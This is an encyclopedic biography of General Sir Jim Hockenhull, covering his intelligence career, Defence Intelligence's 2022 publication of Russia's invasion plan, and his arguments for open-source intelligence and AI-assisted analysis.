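# General Sir Jim Hockenhull: intelligence officer and Commander of UK Strategic Command

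## Career, honours and retirement, 1986 to 2026

General Sir Jim Hockenhull (born 27 July 1964) is a retired British Army intelligence officer. He joined the Intelligence Corps in 1986 and became Chief of Defence Intelligence in December 2018. From May 2022 to March 2026 he led UK Strategic Command, a joint command of more than 22,000 people, which the Ministry of Defence renamed Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC) during his tenure. As its commander he was a full general, a four-star rank in NATO terms and the highest in normal use in the British Army.

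Intelligence specialists seldom rise that far. The army has tended to pick its most senior commanders from the infantry, the tank regiments and the artillery, whose officers lead large numbers of troops from early in their careers. An intelligence officer more often runs a small team or advises a commander. The three army generals who held the command before Hockenhull came from the artillery, the tanks and the infantry.

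The Intelligence Corps is the army corps whose soldiers specialise in collecting and analysing intelligence. Defence Intelligence is the Ministry of Defence's own intelligence organisation, with civilian and military staff. It is separate from MI5 (security at home), MI6 (agents abroad) and GCHQ (intercepted communications). Strategic Command held what the army, navy and air force all need but none should own alone. Forces News' *Sir Jim Hockenhull*, a profile based on an interview with him, lists medical services, intelligence, logistics, digital systems, cyber, special forces, training and overseas bases. The command also ran operations abroad through the Permanent Joint Headquarters. In 2022 Hockenhull moved from Defence Intelligence to take charge of Strategic Command, of which Defence Intelligence was a part.

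Hockenhull spent his early career almost entirely in secret intelligence, which comes from sources that a government must protect, such as an agent inside an armed group or an intercepted telephone call. If opponents discover a source, they can cut it off, and an agent may die. Open-source intelligence comes from information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images or social media posts.

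### Education and Northern Ireland, 1986 to 2003

Hockenhull went to the Royal Hospital School in Suffolk and read Politics at the University of York on a university cadetship, an army scheme that supports students who will later serve as officers. He was commissioned in 1986 and later earned a master's degree from Cranfield University. His official biography, *General Sir Jim Hockenhull KBE ADC Gen*, also lists a visiting fellowship at Pembroke College, Oxford. Other biographical accounts place the fellowship at Pembroke College, Cambridge, and cite that college's list of fellows. Cambridge is more likely, because the college's own records are probably more reliable on this point than a ministry's biography.

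DGI's *Lt General James Hockenhull*, a speaker's biography for a defence conference, gives the most detailed account of his postings up to 2018. He began as a platoon commander with the King's Own Royal Border Regiment in Northern Ireland, then held intelligence appointments in Britain, Cyprus and Berlin. Between 1991 and 2003 he spent eight years in Northern Ireland over three tours with the Joint Support Group, as a detachment commander, a company commander and then commanding officer. Between tours he attended the Army Command and Staff College and worked on the army's long-term plans at the Ministry of Defence.

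The Joint Support Group ran agents, people inside paramilitary organisations who secretly passed information to the army. The *Kenova Final Report* of Operation Kenova, an independent police investigation into an army agent codenamed Stakeknife, gives the unit's history. The army formed the unit in January 1982 as the Force Research Unit, to put the recruitment and control of agents across Northern Ireland under one organisation. It became publicly known during the investigation and prosecution of Brian Nelson, another army agent, and took the name Joint Support Group in 1991. Hockenhull's first tour therefore began in 1991 or later. In April 2007, four years after his last tour, the army moved the unit back to Great Britain.

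A second official inquiry, the Billy Wright Inquiry into the murder of a loyalist paramilitary leader in the Maze prison, described the unit as it stood in the 1990s. The Broken Elbow's *How British Military Intelligence Operated During The Troubles* reprints the inquiry's passage on army intelligence. The unit had a few hundred members, including civilians, under a lieutenant colonel from the Intelligence Corps. It only ran agents and did no technical surveillance. Its five detachments matched the regions of the police Special Branch, and each detachment commander normally met a Special Branch counterpart every day to compare what their agents were reporting. Handlers wrote up each agent's information and graded it under the detachment commander's direction. The grade determined which police and army readers received the report.

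Operation Kenova also described the responsibilities of commanders in the Force Research Unit. A detachment commander controlled the handlers, assigned tasks to their agents and kept the records. The commanding officer coordinated agent operations across all of Northern Ireland, received the plans for approaching possible recruits and was responsible for the handlers' physical safety. Hockenhull held both jobs in the renamed unit, though its internal organisation may have changed by the time he led it.

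The same report's annex on army intelligence describes the law and regulations governing the unit's use of agents during the Troubles as wholly inadequate, especially where agents committed crimes as part of their cover. The army's directives made penetrating terrorist groups the main aim but forbade anyone to authorise an illegal act, even though membership of almost any of those groups was itself a crime. Former members indicated in interviews that handlers had no legal advice at the operational level until 1994. The findings concern the organisation and the governments that failed to give it a legal framework. The annex does not name Hockenhull and offers no basis for any conclusion about his own conduct.

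According to his biographies, he spent about ten years on operations. Eight of those were in this unit, where he learned a closely guarded kind of intelligence work in which a careless sentence in a report can identify the person who supplied the information.

### Planning posts and the return to intelligence, 2003 to 2018

After leaving Northern Ireland, Hockenhull spent about six years outside intelligence work. In 2003 he became the British exchange instructor at the United States Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where mid-career officers learn to plan and run operations. The exchange included six months teaching at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California.

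In December 2005 he went to Baghdad as chief of campaign plans at the headquarters of Multi-National Force Iraq, the American-led coalition. According to DGI, he wrote its campaign plan for 2006 and its campaign assessment. A campaign plan sets out a force's aims over months or years, the order in which to pursue them, and the troops and money to be used. A campaign assessment is a review of whether the plan is working. This was a considerable responsibility for a British officer in a mostly American headquarters, although such a plan passes through many hands and needs the commanding general's approval.

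From August 2006, as Deputy Director Force Development at the Ministry of Defence, he worked on the future structure of all three services, meaning the kinds of units and equipment the country would need years ahead. After the Higher Command and Staff Course in early 2008, he became chief of plans at the British-led headquarters of NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, and then deployed to Afghanistan.

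He returned to intelligence in 2009, as a brigadier, when he became Director ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance) at Headquarters Land Forces. The post concerned the army's means of finding and watching whatever matters to a commander, whereas his work in Northern Ireland had concerned individual human sources. It later grew into a broader post, Head Information Superiority. The new title suggests that the army had begun to treat information as a single problem rather than thinking in terms of separate sensors.

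Hockenhull returned to planning in September 2011 as Head Military Strategic Planning at the Ministry of Defence. In June 2012, newly promoted to major general, he went to Kabul as director of the Ministry of Defence Advisory Group, whose members advised the Afghan defence ministry. His task was to help its officials run their own department, which was neither intelligence nor planning in the usual sense.

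On 19 July 2014 he became Colonel Commandant of the Intelligence Corps, its ceremonial head, and he held the role until 2026. He succeeded General Sir Nicholas Houghton (London Gazette, 2014), who came from the Green Howards, an infantry regiment, rather than from the corps itself.

Late in 2014 he filled in for three months as Deputy Chief of Defence Intelligence, a civilian post that was temporarily vacant. In March 2015 he became Director Cyber, Intelligence and Information Integration. He stayed in that job for more than three and a half years, longer than in any other post he held between Northern Ireland and Defence Intelligence.

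*Chief of Defence Intelligence*, an official biography from his time in that office, credits him with over 33 years of professional intelligence experience, a figure that counts every year since he joined the army. By the dates of his postings, he spent roughly six of the fifteen years between 2003 and 2018 in intelligence jobs and the other nine or so in teaching, planning and advisory ones. Planners use intelligence that others produce, so in Baghdad and at the Ministry of Defence he had to make decisions with what other people's analysts could tell him, on their timetable.

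### The two senior appointments

Hockenhull became Chief of Defence Intelligence and a lieutenant general on 3 December 2018, according to The London Gazette (2018). The chief is the principal intelligence adviser to the Defence Board, the ministry's senior management. In his time the chief did not yet control every intelligence unit in the armed forces. The ministry brought them together in the Military Intelligence Services only in December 2025, according to *Defence’s next top intelligence officer appointed*, a press release about a later holder of the post. Hockenhull became known outside government near the end of his term, when Defence Intelligence published Russia's plan for invading Ukraine.

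Accounts differ slightly on when Hockenhull left Defence Intelligence, but May 2022 is the best supported date. His official biography, *General Sir Jim Hockenhull KBE ADC Gen*, gives that month as the end of his term as chief. The ministry's announcement of his next job on 29 April, *Lieutenant General Sir James Hockenhull appointed new Commander United Kingdom Strategic Command*, still called him the current chief. The London Gazette (2022) dates his new command and his promotion to general to 23 May. None of these sources gives the day he handed over Defence Intelligence.

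Hockenhull calls himself the "Accidental General". He told Forces News that his father had been a non-commissioned officer in the Navy and then a taxi driver, that his mother had built television sets in a factory, and that as a boy he had not known what a general was. He expected to join the army but not to rise in it, and he joined what he called a "slightly odd, small part of the Army". His description of his corps fits the record, but such modesty is common in interviews with senior officers. By 2018 he was hardly an outsider, having held planning posts in London and Baghdad and led an advisory group in Kabul.

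He described the job in similar terms, saying that the heads of the navy, army and air force command, while his role was to support them: "So I really don't command." Strategic Command included special forces and the headquarters for overseas operations, so the statement is literally wrong. It makes more sense as a description of the daily work, because much of what the command produced went to other people's operations.

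In the same interview, Hockenhull explained why he had not competed to become Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces, when the government invited several officers to apply. He said that others were better suited to that kind of leadership, that officers should know their own limitations, and that he could contribute more at Strategic Command. Admiral Sir Tony Radakin took up the post in November 2021, while Hockenhull was still at Defence Intelligence. Hockenhull's explanation is the only first-hand account, but he gave it afterwards, when Radakin was his superior, so it was bound to be gracious.

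In September 2025 the ministry renamed the command Cyber and Specialist Operations Command and changed its remit. Hockenhull stayed in the same post. Official descriptions show some of the change. *Lieutenant General Sir Rob Magowan appointed new Commander*, a press release of 16 December 2025, lists cyber, overseas operations, medical support, intelligence, education and defence attachés among the commander's responsibilities, but not the digital and communication systems included in earlier lists.

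### Honours and retirement

Hockenhull holds three grades of the Order of the British Empire: Member (MBE), Officer (OBE) and Knight Commander (KBE), the last of which carries the title "Sir". He also holds the Queen's Commendation for Valuable Service (QCVS). The periods of service in the table come from The London Gazette (1994) and its *Honours and Awards* (2000 and 2003).

| Honour | Rank at the time | Occasion | Date in the Gazette |
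|---|---|---|---|
| MBE | Captain | Northern Ireland, October 1993 to March 1994 | 22 November 1994 |
| QCVS | Major | Northern Ireland, April to September 1999 | 14 April 2000 |
| OBE | Lieutenant colonel | Northern Ireland, October 2002 to March 2003 | 30 September 2003 |
| KBE | Lieutenant general | New Year Honours 2021 | 31 December 2020 |

Some accounts date the QCVS to 1999, the year of the service, but it was awarded in April 2000. He received the three Northern Ireland honours during his years in the Joint Support Group, one at each rank as he rose. The notices do not name the unit or describe what he did, as one would expect for work with agents.

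He has two American decorations. He received the Bronze Star in 2006, after his service in Iraq, and the Legion of Merit in the degree of Officer in 2017, when he was running cyber, intelligence and information integration.

He handed over CSOC in March 2026, after leading the command for a little under four years. His successor was General Sir Rob Magowan, a Royal Marine who had been deputy commander of Strategic Command from 2020 to 2022. Hockenhull formally retired from the army on 24 June 2026. The notice in The London Gazette (2026) lists him as a lieutenant general with a KCB. Both details look like mistakes, since the Gazette had recorded him in 2022 as a general with a KBE, a knighthood in a different order.

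The *Guest speaker biography* that ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute, published for its 2026 annual dinner also describes him as a general with a KBE. It was written after he left the army but mentions no new job, and he does not appear to have announced one.

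## Chief of Defence Intelligence and the publication of Russia's invasion plan

Defence Intelligence had little contact with journalists when Hockenhull took charge. Its analysts watched for instability abroad, tracked threats to Britain, monitored human rights violations and advised deployed forces and senior officials. It also had the country's only strategic medical intelligence unit, whose staff turned to assessing the threat from COVID-19 during the pandemic.

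In September 2020 Hockenhull gave the first media briefing at Defence Intelligence's base in Cambridgeshire. The ministry's account, *Chief of Defence Intelligence comments on threats the UK will face*, records his warning that Russia and China were challenging the existing order in the "grey zone" between peace and war. He said adversaries were investing in artificial intelligence while also strengthening older methods of influence. As an example of the risks hostile states would take, he cited Salisbury, where Russia tried to kill the defector Sergei Skripal in 2018. These warnings gave no dates and described no planned operation, so they put few sources at risk and could hardly turn out wrong. The Russian invasion plan he published in February 2022 was far more specific.

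### The decision of February 2022

In a rare public interview, Hockenhull told the BBC that he had become convinced in November 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine (*Ukraine war*, 2022). Late that year, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which gives ministers a single assessment drawn from all the intelligence organisations, judged an invasion "highly likely". *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes how officials in London and Washington then began clearing secret material for release.

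About ten days before the invasion, Russia falsely claimed that its forces were withdrawing from the border. In response, Hockenhull wanted Defence Intelligence to post its own reports on Twitter. He found only one person who agreed, he recalled at a London conference covered in The Record's *UK National Cyber Force operations to become 'more embedded' with policing* (2023). Three years later, in an interview he gave after leaving the army, The Record's *Britain's next war won't be an away game*, he identified that person as Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary.

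According to Hockenhull, officials seldom refuse a risky idea outright. They call it interesting and then raise difficulties, which can stop good proposals. Wallace knew the intelligence agencies from his time as security minister and had the seniority to get the proposal through. Hockenhull wondered aloud whether he would have been brave enough with a less senior ally.

On 17 February Defence Intelligence posted a map of the routes it expected Russian forces to take, and ended the post by saying that President Putin could still choose peace. Some people laughed at the map, comparing its arrows to those in *Dad's Army*, a television comedy about elderly wartime volunteers. A week later the main broadcasters were showing similar maps. On the night of the invasion Hockenhull went to bed at about one o'clock. An hour later he got a phone call, cycled back to the ministry and was soon briefing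 the prime minister.

Hockenhull had decided that a single post would not be enough, so he set up a separate team to review classified reports and work out what Defence Intelligence could publish without exposing sources and methods or helping Russia. Defence Intelligence then published daily updates on the war. Many used the fixed vocabulary of British intelligence, in which phrases such as "highly likely" refer to set ranges of probability.

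It is less clear how isolated Hockenhull was. Dylan and Maguire show that the government was already publishing intelligence. On 25 January Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told Parliament about declassified reports of a Russian plan to install a puppet regime in Kyiv. By early February a new unit, the Government Information Cell, was managing such releases across departments. The resistance Hockenhull remembers was therefore probably to the narrower step of a military intelligence organisation publishing its own assessment of an enemy's plan of attack.

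### His case for pre-bunking

Hockenhull calls the method "pre-bunking", which means publishing the truth before an expected false story appears so that the story does not take hold. In Forces News' *Top UK general says decision to publish Putin's Ukraine invasion plan* he argued that a lie takes on a life of its own once it is public. He had told the 2023 conference that the more outrageous a lie is, the harder it is to kill. A correction reaches people who have already heard the false version, but people who hear the truth first can recognise the lie when it comes.

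The method depends on predicting Russia's false pretext as well as its attack, and Hockenhull thought that Russia's habits made this possible. He told The Record that he had seen Russia use false stories as pretexts in Georgia, in Ukraine in 2014 and in Syria, and that nobody had really contested them in advance.

Hockenhull wanted the British public to understand that a long-planned war was coming. He also wanted the Russian leadership to see that Britain knew the plan and was confident enough to show it to the world, not only to ministers and NATO. He connects this with deterrence, arguing that governments still rely too much on the nuclear theories of the 1950s and should ask how they can use superior knowledge to deter an opponent. He rejects the label "psychological operations" for the releases because they told the truth.

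Hockenhull treats publication as one ordinary use of intelligence, alongside exploiting it in secret, basing decisions on it and sharing it with partners. He includes both the work of the wartime codebreakers and the 2022 releases in this range, and adds that each choice is hard for a government to reverse. Lomas (2022), in *Weaponising the truth*, a briefing for the British Army's think tank, quotes a similar view from the director of GCHQ, Sir Jeremy Fleming, who argued that intelligence is worth collecting only if governments use it.

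### The case for secrecy

Publishing intelligence can destroy its source. In 1927 the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, read decrypted Soviet telegrams to Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers could read far less of its most secret diplomatic traffic. An opponent who suspects a leak can also exploit it. Shortly before the 2022 invasion, Burton Gerber, a former head of the CIA's Moscow station, warned that Putin might be planting threats for Western agencies to find.

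Hockenhull points to the clearance team as the safeguard against exposing sources. Most of the British and American releases were general statements with the detail removed, which lowered the risk, but nobody outside government can tell whether Russia found and shut off a source afterwards. Removing detail also made the claims harder for the public to check. When an American spokesman described an alleged Russian plan for a staged video, a reporter asked to see the declassified evidence, and the spokesman replied that he had just delivered it.

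Britain also had a bad precedent. In September 2002 the government published a dossier, based on JIC assessments, on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Lomas writes that the dossier still "casts a long shadow", and in early 2022 Russian officials cited Iraq to discredit the new warnings. Hockenhull did not mention the dossier in his 2026 interview. His insistence that he was telling the truth does not fully answer the comparison, since ministers in 2002 also presented their claims as true. A better answer is that Russia had moved field hospitals and bridging units to the border, open-source analysts could see the build-up for themselves, and the map could be checked against events within a week.

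A related worry is that intelligence becomes political once ministers use it in public, because caveats are lost and analysts may feel pressure to sound certain. Dylan and Maguire were somewhat reassured that intelligence officials led the effort in 2022 and politicians supported it. Hockenhull's account agrees with this, since he took the idea to the minister. But he also describes working with Wallace to persuade the rest of government that the invasion was coming, and treats the releases and the supply of anti-tank weapons to Ukraine as parts of one effort. In his 2004 review of the Iraq intelligence, Lord Butler had called for a clearer line between assessment and advocacy. An intelligence chief who works with a minister to persuade the rest of government is close to that line, even when his assessment is correct.

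Publishing an opponent's plans may also provoke them. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow often kept quiet about each other's covert operations, which left both sides room to back down. Dylan and Maguire ask whether Putin, once exposed, could have called off the invasion without losing face. Hockenhull's recorded reply is about arming Ukraine, which colleagues feared would provoke Russia. He reasoned that Russia was going to invade anyway, so provocation could do little further harm. The same reasoning applies to publication, but only for someone sure that Russia would invade, because provoking an undecided Putin could have mattered a great deal. Hockenhull accepts that colleagues who were less convinced weighed the risk differently.

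### What the releases achieved

The releases did not prevent the invasion, although Johnson had told Parliament in January that declassification was meant to help deter it. Only Russian records could show whether exposing the plan delayed or altered it.

There is better evidence that publishing the intelligence spoiled Russia's pretexts for invading. Russia accused Ukraine of provocations and genocide, but by then Western governments had spent weeks warning that it would invent justifications. Dylan and Maguire judge that this undercut a tactic that had worked well for Russia before. They also note that independent analysts exposed many of the fabrications with little help from any government. Hockenhull told the BBC that warnings about chemical and biological weapons had helped to stop Russia staging attacks and blaming others. That is possible, but he gave no evidence, and it is difficult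 to prove why such attacks did not happen.

The public releases had a mixed effect on allies. In December 2021 the new German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, seemed to want a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February he was calling the Russian claims of genocide ridiculous, but he did not change German policy on arms for Ukraine or the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline until Russia recognised Ukraine's breakaway provinces and then invaded. French intelligence believed until shortly before the invasion that Russia was bluffing, and the head of French military intelligence later lost his job. The effect of the public releases is hard to isolate because Britain and the United States were also sharing far more detailed material with allies in private. Hockenhull's map can have contributed only a small part of it, because it appeared weeks into the campaign.

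The releases reached a wide audience and gave anyone who was paying attention a week's notice of the invasion routes, but it is harder to say how far they improved the British public's understanding. Dylan and Maguire welcome the practice overall, provided that agencies protect their sources and the independence of their analysts. They were writing in the first months of the war and relied heavily on press reports and officials' statements.

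### The forecasts on Ukraine

Defence Intelligence correctly predicted Russia's invasion and the outline of its plan. Hockenhull told The Record that Russia expected to take Kyiv in five to seven days and to complete most of the operation in about 35 days. He says he always thought this timetable "ridiculous", though he believed that Russia ought to have had overwhelming force.

About a week before the invasion, Hockenhull's staff wrote an assessment of Russia's weaknesses, listing poor logistics, doubtful morale, badly trained conscripts, weak coordination between land and air forces, and a plan that depended on quick success. They did not imagine that all of these would affect the invasion at the same time. Hockenhull admitted this four years later, and had already said much the same to the BBC in August 2022.

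Defence Intelligence knew less about the Ukrainian side than the Russian side. The Ukrainians guarded their plans closely, sometimes even from one another, and Defence Intelligence struggled to judge how the two armies would compare in battle. Ukrainian resistance and Western unity were stronger than it had expected.

In the BBC interview, Hockenhull also predicted a long war, with no decisive action by either side in 2022. He thought it unrealistic to expect a decisive shift in the south in the coming months. He was right about the length of the war. But Ukraine recaptured most of the occupied part of the Kharkiv region in September, and Russian troops abandoned the southern city of Kherson in November. Neither event decided the war, so his forecast was correct if "decisive" is read strictly, though it was a poor guide to the next three months in the south.

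Hockenhull's general defence against such criticism is that "when you use intelligence, you change the situation." People act on a warning, and their actions help prevent what it predicted. Dylan and Maguire call this a self-negating prophecy and give an example from 1961, when Britain sent troops to Kuwait because its intelligence officers expected an Iraqi attack. The attack never came, which made the assessment look wrong.

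Acting on a forecast can change the outcome, but if that excused every miss, no forecast could ever fail. Analysts should therefore state beforehand what they expect if nobody acts and what they expect if somebody does, so that critics can ask whether the action made the difference. Hockenhull claims only that intelligence was "part of the reason" for Russia's failure, and the large amount of intelligence Britain was passing to Ukraine is a plausible cause. It may explain some of what went wrong for Russia around Kyiv, but not the badly trained conscripts or how little Defence Intelligence knew about Ukraine's plans before the fighting began.

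### The fall of Kabul

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, also while Hockenhull was chief. The city fell sooner than the government expected, and action taken on the warning cannot explain the error.

In the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) of 26 October, Wallace said analysts had thought it possible that the Afghan government would collapse in 2021 but likely that it would last into 2022. They held this view almost until the end. He agreed with an MP that they had the sequence broadly right but the pace wrong. The Irish Times' *Raab blames British intelligence services for Afghanistan evacuation failings* reports that the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, had told MPs that the JIC and the military both backed a central forecast of steady deterioration after the troops left. OODA Loop, a security news site, counted nearly two dozen assessments by four US agencies, none of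 which predicted the speed of the takeover.

None of this testimony distinguishes Defence Intelligence's own forecast from the shared view. Kevan Jones, an MP on both the Defence Committee and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, pointed out that JIC assessments combine Foreign Office reporting, defence intelligence and other sources. The Intelligence and Security Committee had asked to see those assessments.

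Raab nevertheless blamed "military intelligence". General Sir Nick Carter, then Chief of the Defence Staff, denied that it had failed. In Forces News' *Afghanistan* he conceded that "everybody got it wrong" on the pace, but maintained that many assessments were that Kabul would fall that year, which is hard to reconcile with Raab's account. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Missing in action* (2022) identified "systemic failures of intelligence, diplomacy, planning and preparation" and held ministers responsible for the policy. ITV News' *Three things we didn't learn from MPs grilling Raab on the crisis* (2021) attributed the failure to analysis rather than collection. If so, the criticism applies more directly to Defence Intelligence, since analysis is much of its work, but it also applies to the JIC.

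Wallace explained the error by saying that sources flee as a regime collapses, so analysts have the least information when events are moving fastest. Carter, in the Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021) of 9 November, described how the Taliban had bought the allegiance of provincial capitals within about a week, with little fighting. The Foreign Affairs Committee heard that analysts had counted Afghan troops and equipment rather than assessing things that are harder to measure, such as motivation. Six months later Defence Intelligence made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Ukrainian army's will to fight.

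Carter also said he had sounded optimistic in public in early August because Afghans were listening, and a frank account of their army's weaknesses would have undermined their government further. His reason was respectable, but it meant that the British public heard a judgement shaped for its effect in Kabul.

### The public case for defence

After retiring, Hockenhull extended his argument for openness from Russia's invasion to defence policy as a whole. He told The Record that officials keep most of what they know about threats to Britain classified while asking the public to pay for the response, and so expect people "to trust us without seeing the evidence". Repeating that war is possible does not persuade someone who may wait longer for an operation or see less spent on a child's school. It also does not help when officials disagree about the year war might come.

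He wants people inside and outside government to run a long campaign of explanation that reaches beyond news programmes, which most people do not follow. He thinks the government went straight from its Strategic Defence Review to the question of money, with little attention to the people who would pay. He wants the campaign to cover the cyber attacks he regards as certain, as well as sabotage, espionage and attacks on undersea cables, which may come well before any major war.

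This is a harder task than the one he took on in 2022. Anyone could check the map against events within a week, but there may never be such a clear test of a warning about sabotage over the next decade. The purpose is different too. Officials who publish intelligence to win support for their department's budget have an interest in making the threat look large, so the public would need some way to check their claims, such as scrutiny by a parliamentary committee with access to the underlying reports.

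## Open sources and AI: his argument and where it came from

Alongside his case for publishing intelligence, Hockenhull argued that Defence Intelligence should build its basic picture of the world from open sources and keep secret sources for questions that open ones could not answer. This would work only if software took over much of the sorting, so he usually discussed AI in the same speeches.

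### The remarks of 2019 and 2021

He made the argument in September 2019, nine months after becoming chief, at DSEI, an arms fair held in London every two years. "Publicly available data is the future backbone of situational awareness," he said, according to Strategic Study India's *UK Chief of Defence Intelligence looks to OSINT* (2019). Situational awareness means knowing what is happening around a force, and OSINT stands for open-source intelligence. He said commercial satellite data had already transformed his organisation's understanding of events, but working methods from the Cold War and counter-terrorism no longer suited the job, and some of the work would have to go to outside firms. He also thought AI might determine who won future wars.

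At DSEI in September 2021 he sounded more impatient. Defence people "talk a good game" on AI and cloud computing, he said in a speech covered in Monch's *OSINT, AI, Machine Learning*, but with limited exceptions they had come nowhere near using what the technology offered. Ripley's *UK to deploy more intelligence personnel to monitor Russia and China* reports that Defence Intelligence already had image recognition for satellite pictures and machine translation, which were presumably among the exceptions.

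No analyst can read every social media post from a war zone the way they could read a handful of agent reports. In Defense News' *British military intel chief has ambitious plans for automation* (2021), Hockenhull said many of his analysts winced at the idea of still more information and wanted a way to manage it. He therefore planned to start with mature automation, which would take over repetitive tasks. "Real" AI would come later and would bring problems of "exploitability, fragility and ethics". He also asked companies for data with open interfaces that his staff's own tools could use, instead of closed packages of data and software.

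A later parliamentary inquiry supported his complaint about slow progress. It found that British defence AI was still underdeveloped and moving too slowly, as Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield* reports.

### The RUSI talk of November 2022

Hockenhull gave the fullest version of the argument in November 2022, six months after he took over Strategic Command, in an online talk to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The ministry published the text on 9 December. Hockenhull, in *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war*, reminded his audience that governments had been collecting foreign broadcasts and publications since the 1940s. Technology had changed the scale and the speed, and had let large numbers of ordinary people take part. He described six effects in Ukraine:

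1. Commercial satellite images, technical data and social media gave early warning, showing Russian deployments from the spring of 2021 onwards.
2. The public in Ukraine and the West could follow events for themselves, which strengthened support for Ukraine. Open-source analysts, for instance, quickly exposed Russia's false claim of a withdrawal in February 2022.
3. Russia's staged pretexts largely failed, because people already knew enough to recognise them.
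4. Almost every phone became a sensor, and robust commercial networks gave information another route when Russia jammed military communications.
5. Ukrainians reported Russian units through standard chatbots, so analysts could compare many accounts instead of estimating the accuracy of one.
6. The fog of war lifted somewhat. Analysts could assess battle damage, gauge public feeling and track how Russian propaganda spread.

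The phones and the chatbots are nearly the same effect, and he gave no figures for any of the six. He warned that confirmation bias and availability bias were distorting the lessons people drew from the war, because they noticed whatever supported their existing views or was easiest to find. He returned to the point in February 2024, saying in *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain* that anyone who screwed up their eyes tightly enough could learn any lesson they wanted from Ukraine.

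He explained the lifting of the fog by comparing intelligence work to a jigsaw. For much of his career he had too few pieces and no lid with the picture on it, so he placed what he had and imagined the rest. Open sources still do not supply the lid, but they supply an almost infinite number of pieces, from which an analyst can make an almost infinite number of pictures. The analyst's main difficulty changes from filling gaps to choosing among pictures that all fit some of the evidence, and Hockenhull wanted secret intelligence to help with the choice. Jones (2026), a later chief of Defence Intelligence, described a similar task in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, where he spoke of finding "the signal in the noise".

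Hockenhull also argued that open sources had limits. In Ukraine, he said, they had been strong on what was happening, where and when, but much weaker on why it was happening and what would come next, and commentators who moved from the first kind of question to the second often went wrong. An episode described in *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security* (Janjeva, Harris and Byrne, 2022) fits this pattern. On the first day of the invasion, researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California followed traffic-jam alerts on Google Maps and saw a Russian column moving from Belgorod towards the border before the news was widely known. The traffic data showed where and when the column was moving, but it could not have shown how long Russia expected the campaign to last, which Defence Intelligence did know.

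### What the two "fifths" measure

In 2021 Hockenhull said that highly classified information was "perhaps about a fifth" of what he needed. In 2022 he said that open sources contributed about 20 per cent of current processes, and that defence had to invert the ratio. Inverting it would raise open sources to about 80 per cent and leave a fifth for secret ones, which is roughly the mix he said he needed in 2021. The figures do not match exactly, because much official material is neither highly classified nor open.

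He did not say what he was counting, which might have been documents, analysts' hours or judgements that depended on each kind of source, and these could give very different answers. A thousand satellite images may matter less to a decision than one report from inside the Kremlin. Janjeva and colleagues interviewed 34 people in government, industry and elsewhere. They quote his 2021 figure beside one official's guess that open-source work received as little as 1 per cent of the funding of classified work but produced between 35 and 90 per cent of the intelligence, a range so wide that nobody can have been measuring it properly.

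Hockenhull linked his 20 per cent to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a small share of causes produces most of the results. The principle fits poorly with his argument, because if it holds for intelligence, the secret 20 per cent could still produce most of the insight after the change he wanted. His percentages are best read as indicating the direction of that change.

### The threat formula

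In the same talk he proposed changing how defence staff think about threats. They usually define a threat as capability plus intent, or what an opponent can do plus what it wants to do. Hockenhull wanted to divide that sum by the context when the context is largely benign, and multiply it by the context when it is contested. He gave no numbers, so the ones below are invented, with capability and intent on a scale from 0 to 10 and context set at 2 throughout.

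| Invented case | Capability | Intent | Context | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival in a calm region | 6 | 4 | Benign | (6 + 4) ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Same rival during a border crisis | 6 | 4 | Contested | (6 + 4) × 2 = 20 |
| Well-armed ally in a calm region | 9 | 0 | Benign | (9 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4.5 |
| Same ally in a contested region | 9 | 0 | Contested | (9 + 0) × 2 = 18 |

The first two rows show why he wanted context. The same army with the same aims is more dangerous in a crisis, when forces are close together and each side is likely to misread the other. An analyst who only counted tanks and guessed at intentions would miss the difference. Hockenhull thought open sources were especially good at supplying context, because they did so faster and in more depth than older methods.

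The formula does not work as arithmetic because it adds its terms. The ally with no hostile intent scores almost as high as the rival in a calm region, and far higher once the region becomes contested. Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the older formula to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, who multiplied estimated capability by estimated intent, so the threat is zero if either is zero. Adding does still register a strong state with no present hostility, which is useful because intentions can change faster than armies. But an analyst who adds should describe the result as potential danger.

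Context causes a second problem. In the example, the threat jumps from 5 to 20 when the label changes from benign to contested, with nothing in between. If the context value were below 1, dividing by it would also raise the threat in a calm region instead of lowering it. A single multiplier, below 1 in calm conditions and above 1 in tense ones, would fix both faults. Hockenhull was probably offering analysts a memory aid rather than a method of calculation.

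Others in Defence Intelligence used a different third term from Hockenhull's. One of its speakers at DSEI 2019 described threat as a blend of capability, intent and opportunity, in a talk whose text the Ministry of Defence (2019) released under freedom of information law. Britain can reduce an opponent's opportunity through the posture of its forces and the messages it sends, so this version is more useful for deciding what to do about a threat. Hockenhull's is more useful for judging how serious the threat is.

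### Objections to putting open sources first

False material is the most obvious difficulty. Footage of a riot can reappear online as proof of a war crime, and a fake may do its damage before anyone disproves it. Janjeva and colleagues also warn of "poisoned" data. An opponent who learns what British analysts look at can plant material there for them to collect. Comparing many reports, as the Ukrainians did, is a good defence against honest mistakes but a weaker one against a coordinated lie, because a hundred accounts repeating the same invention are really one source.

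Secret sources also lie, but intelligence organisations have spent decades learning how to test them. In Northern Ireland, Hockenhull's unit graded every agent's information before passing it on. Janjeva and colleagues found no equivalent system for open sources in government, where individual analysts were often responsible for checking. Some investigators outside government did better, backing a published investigation with 100 to 150 pages of evidence and asking outsiders to find fault with it. Hockenhull accepted that the open-source community sometimes pursued futile lines of inquiry, and recalled people asking him whether something was true because they had seen it on social media.

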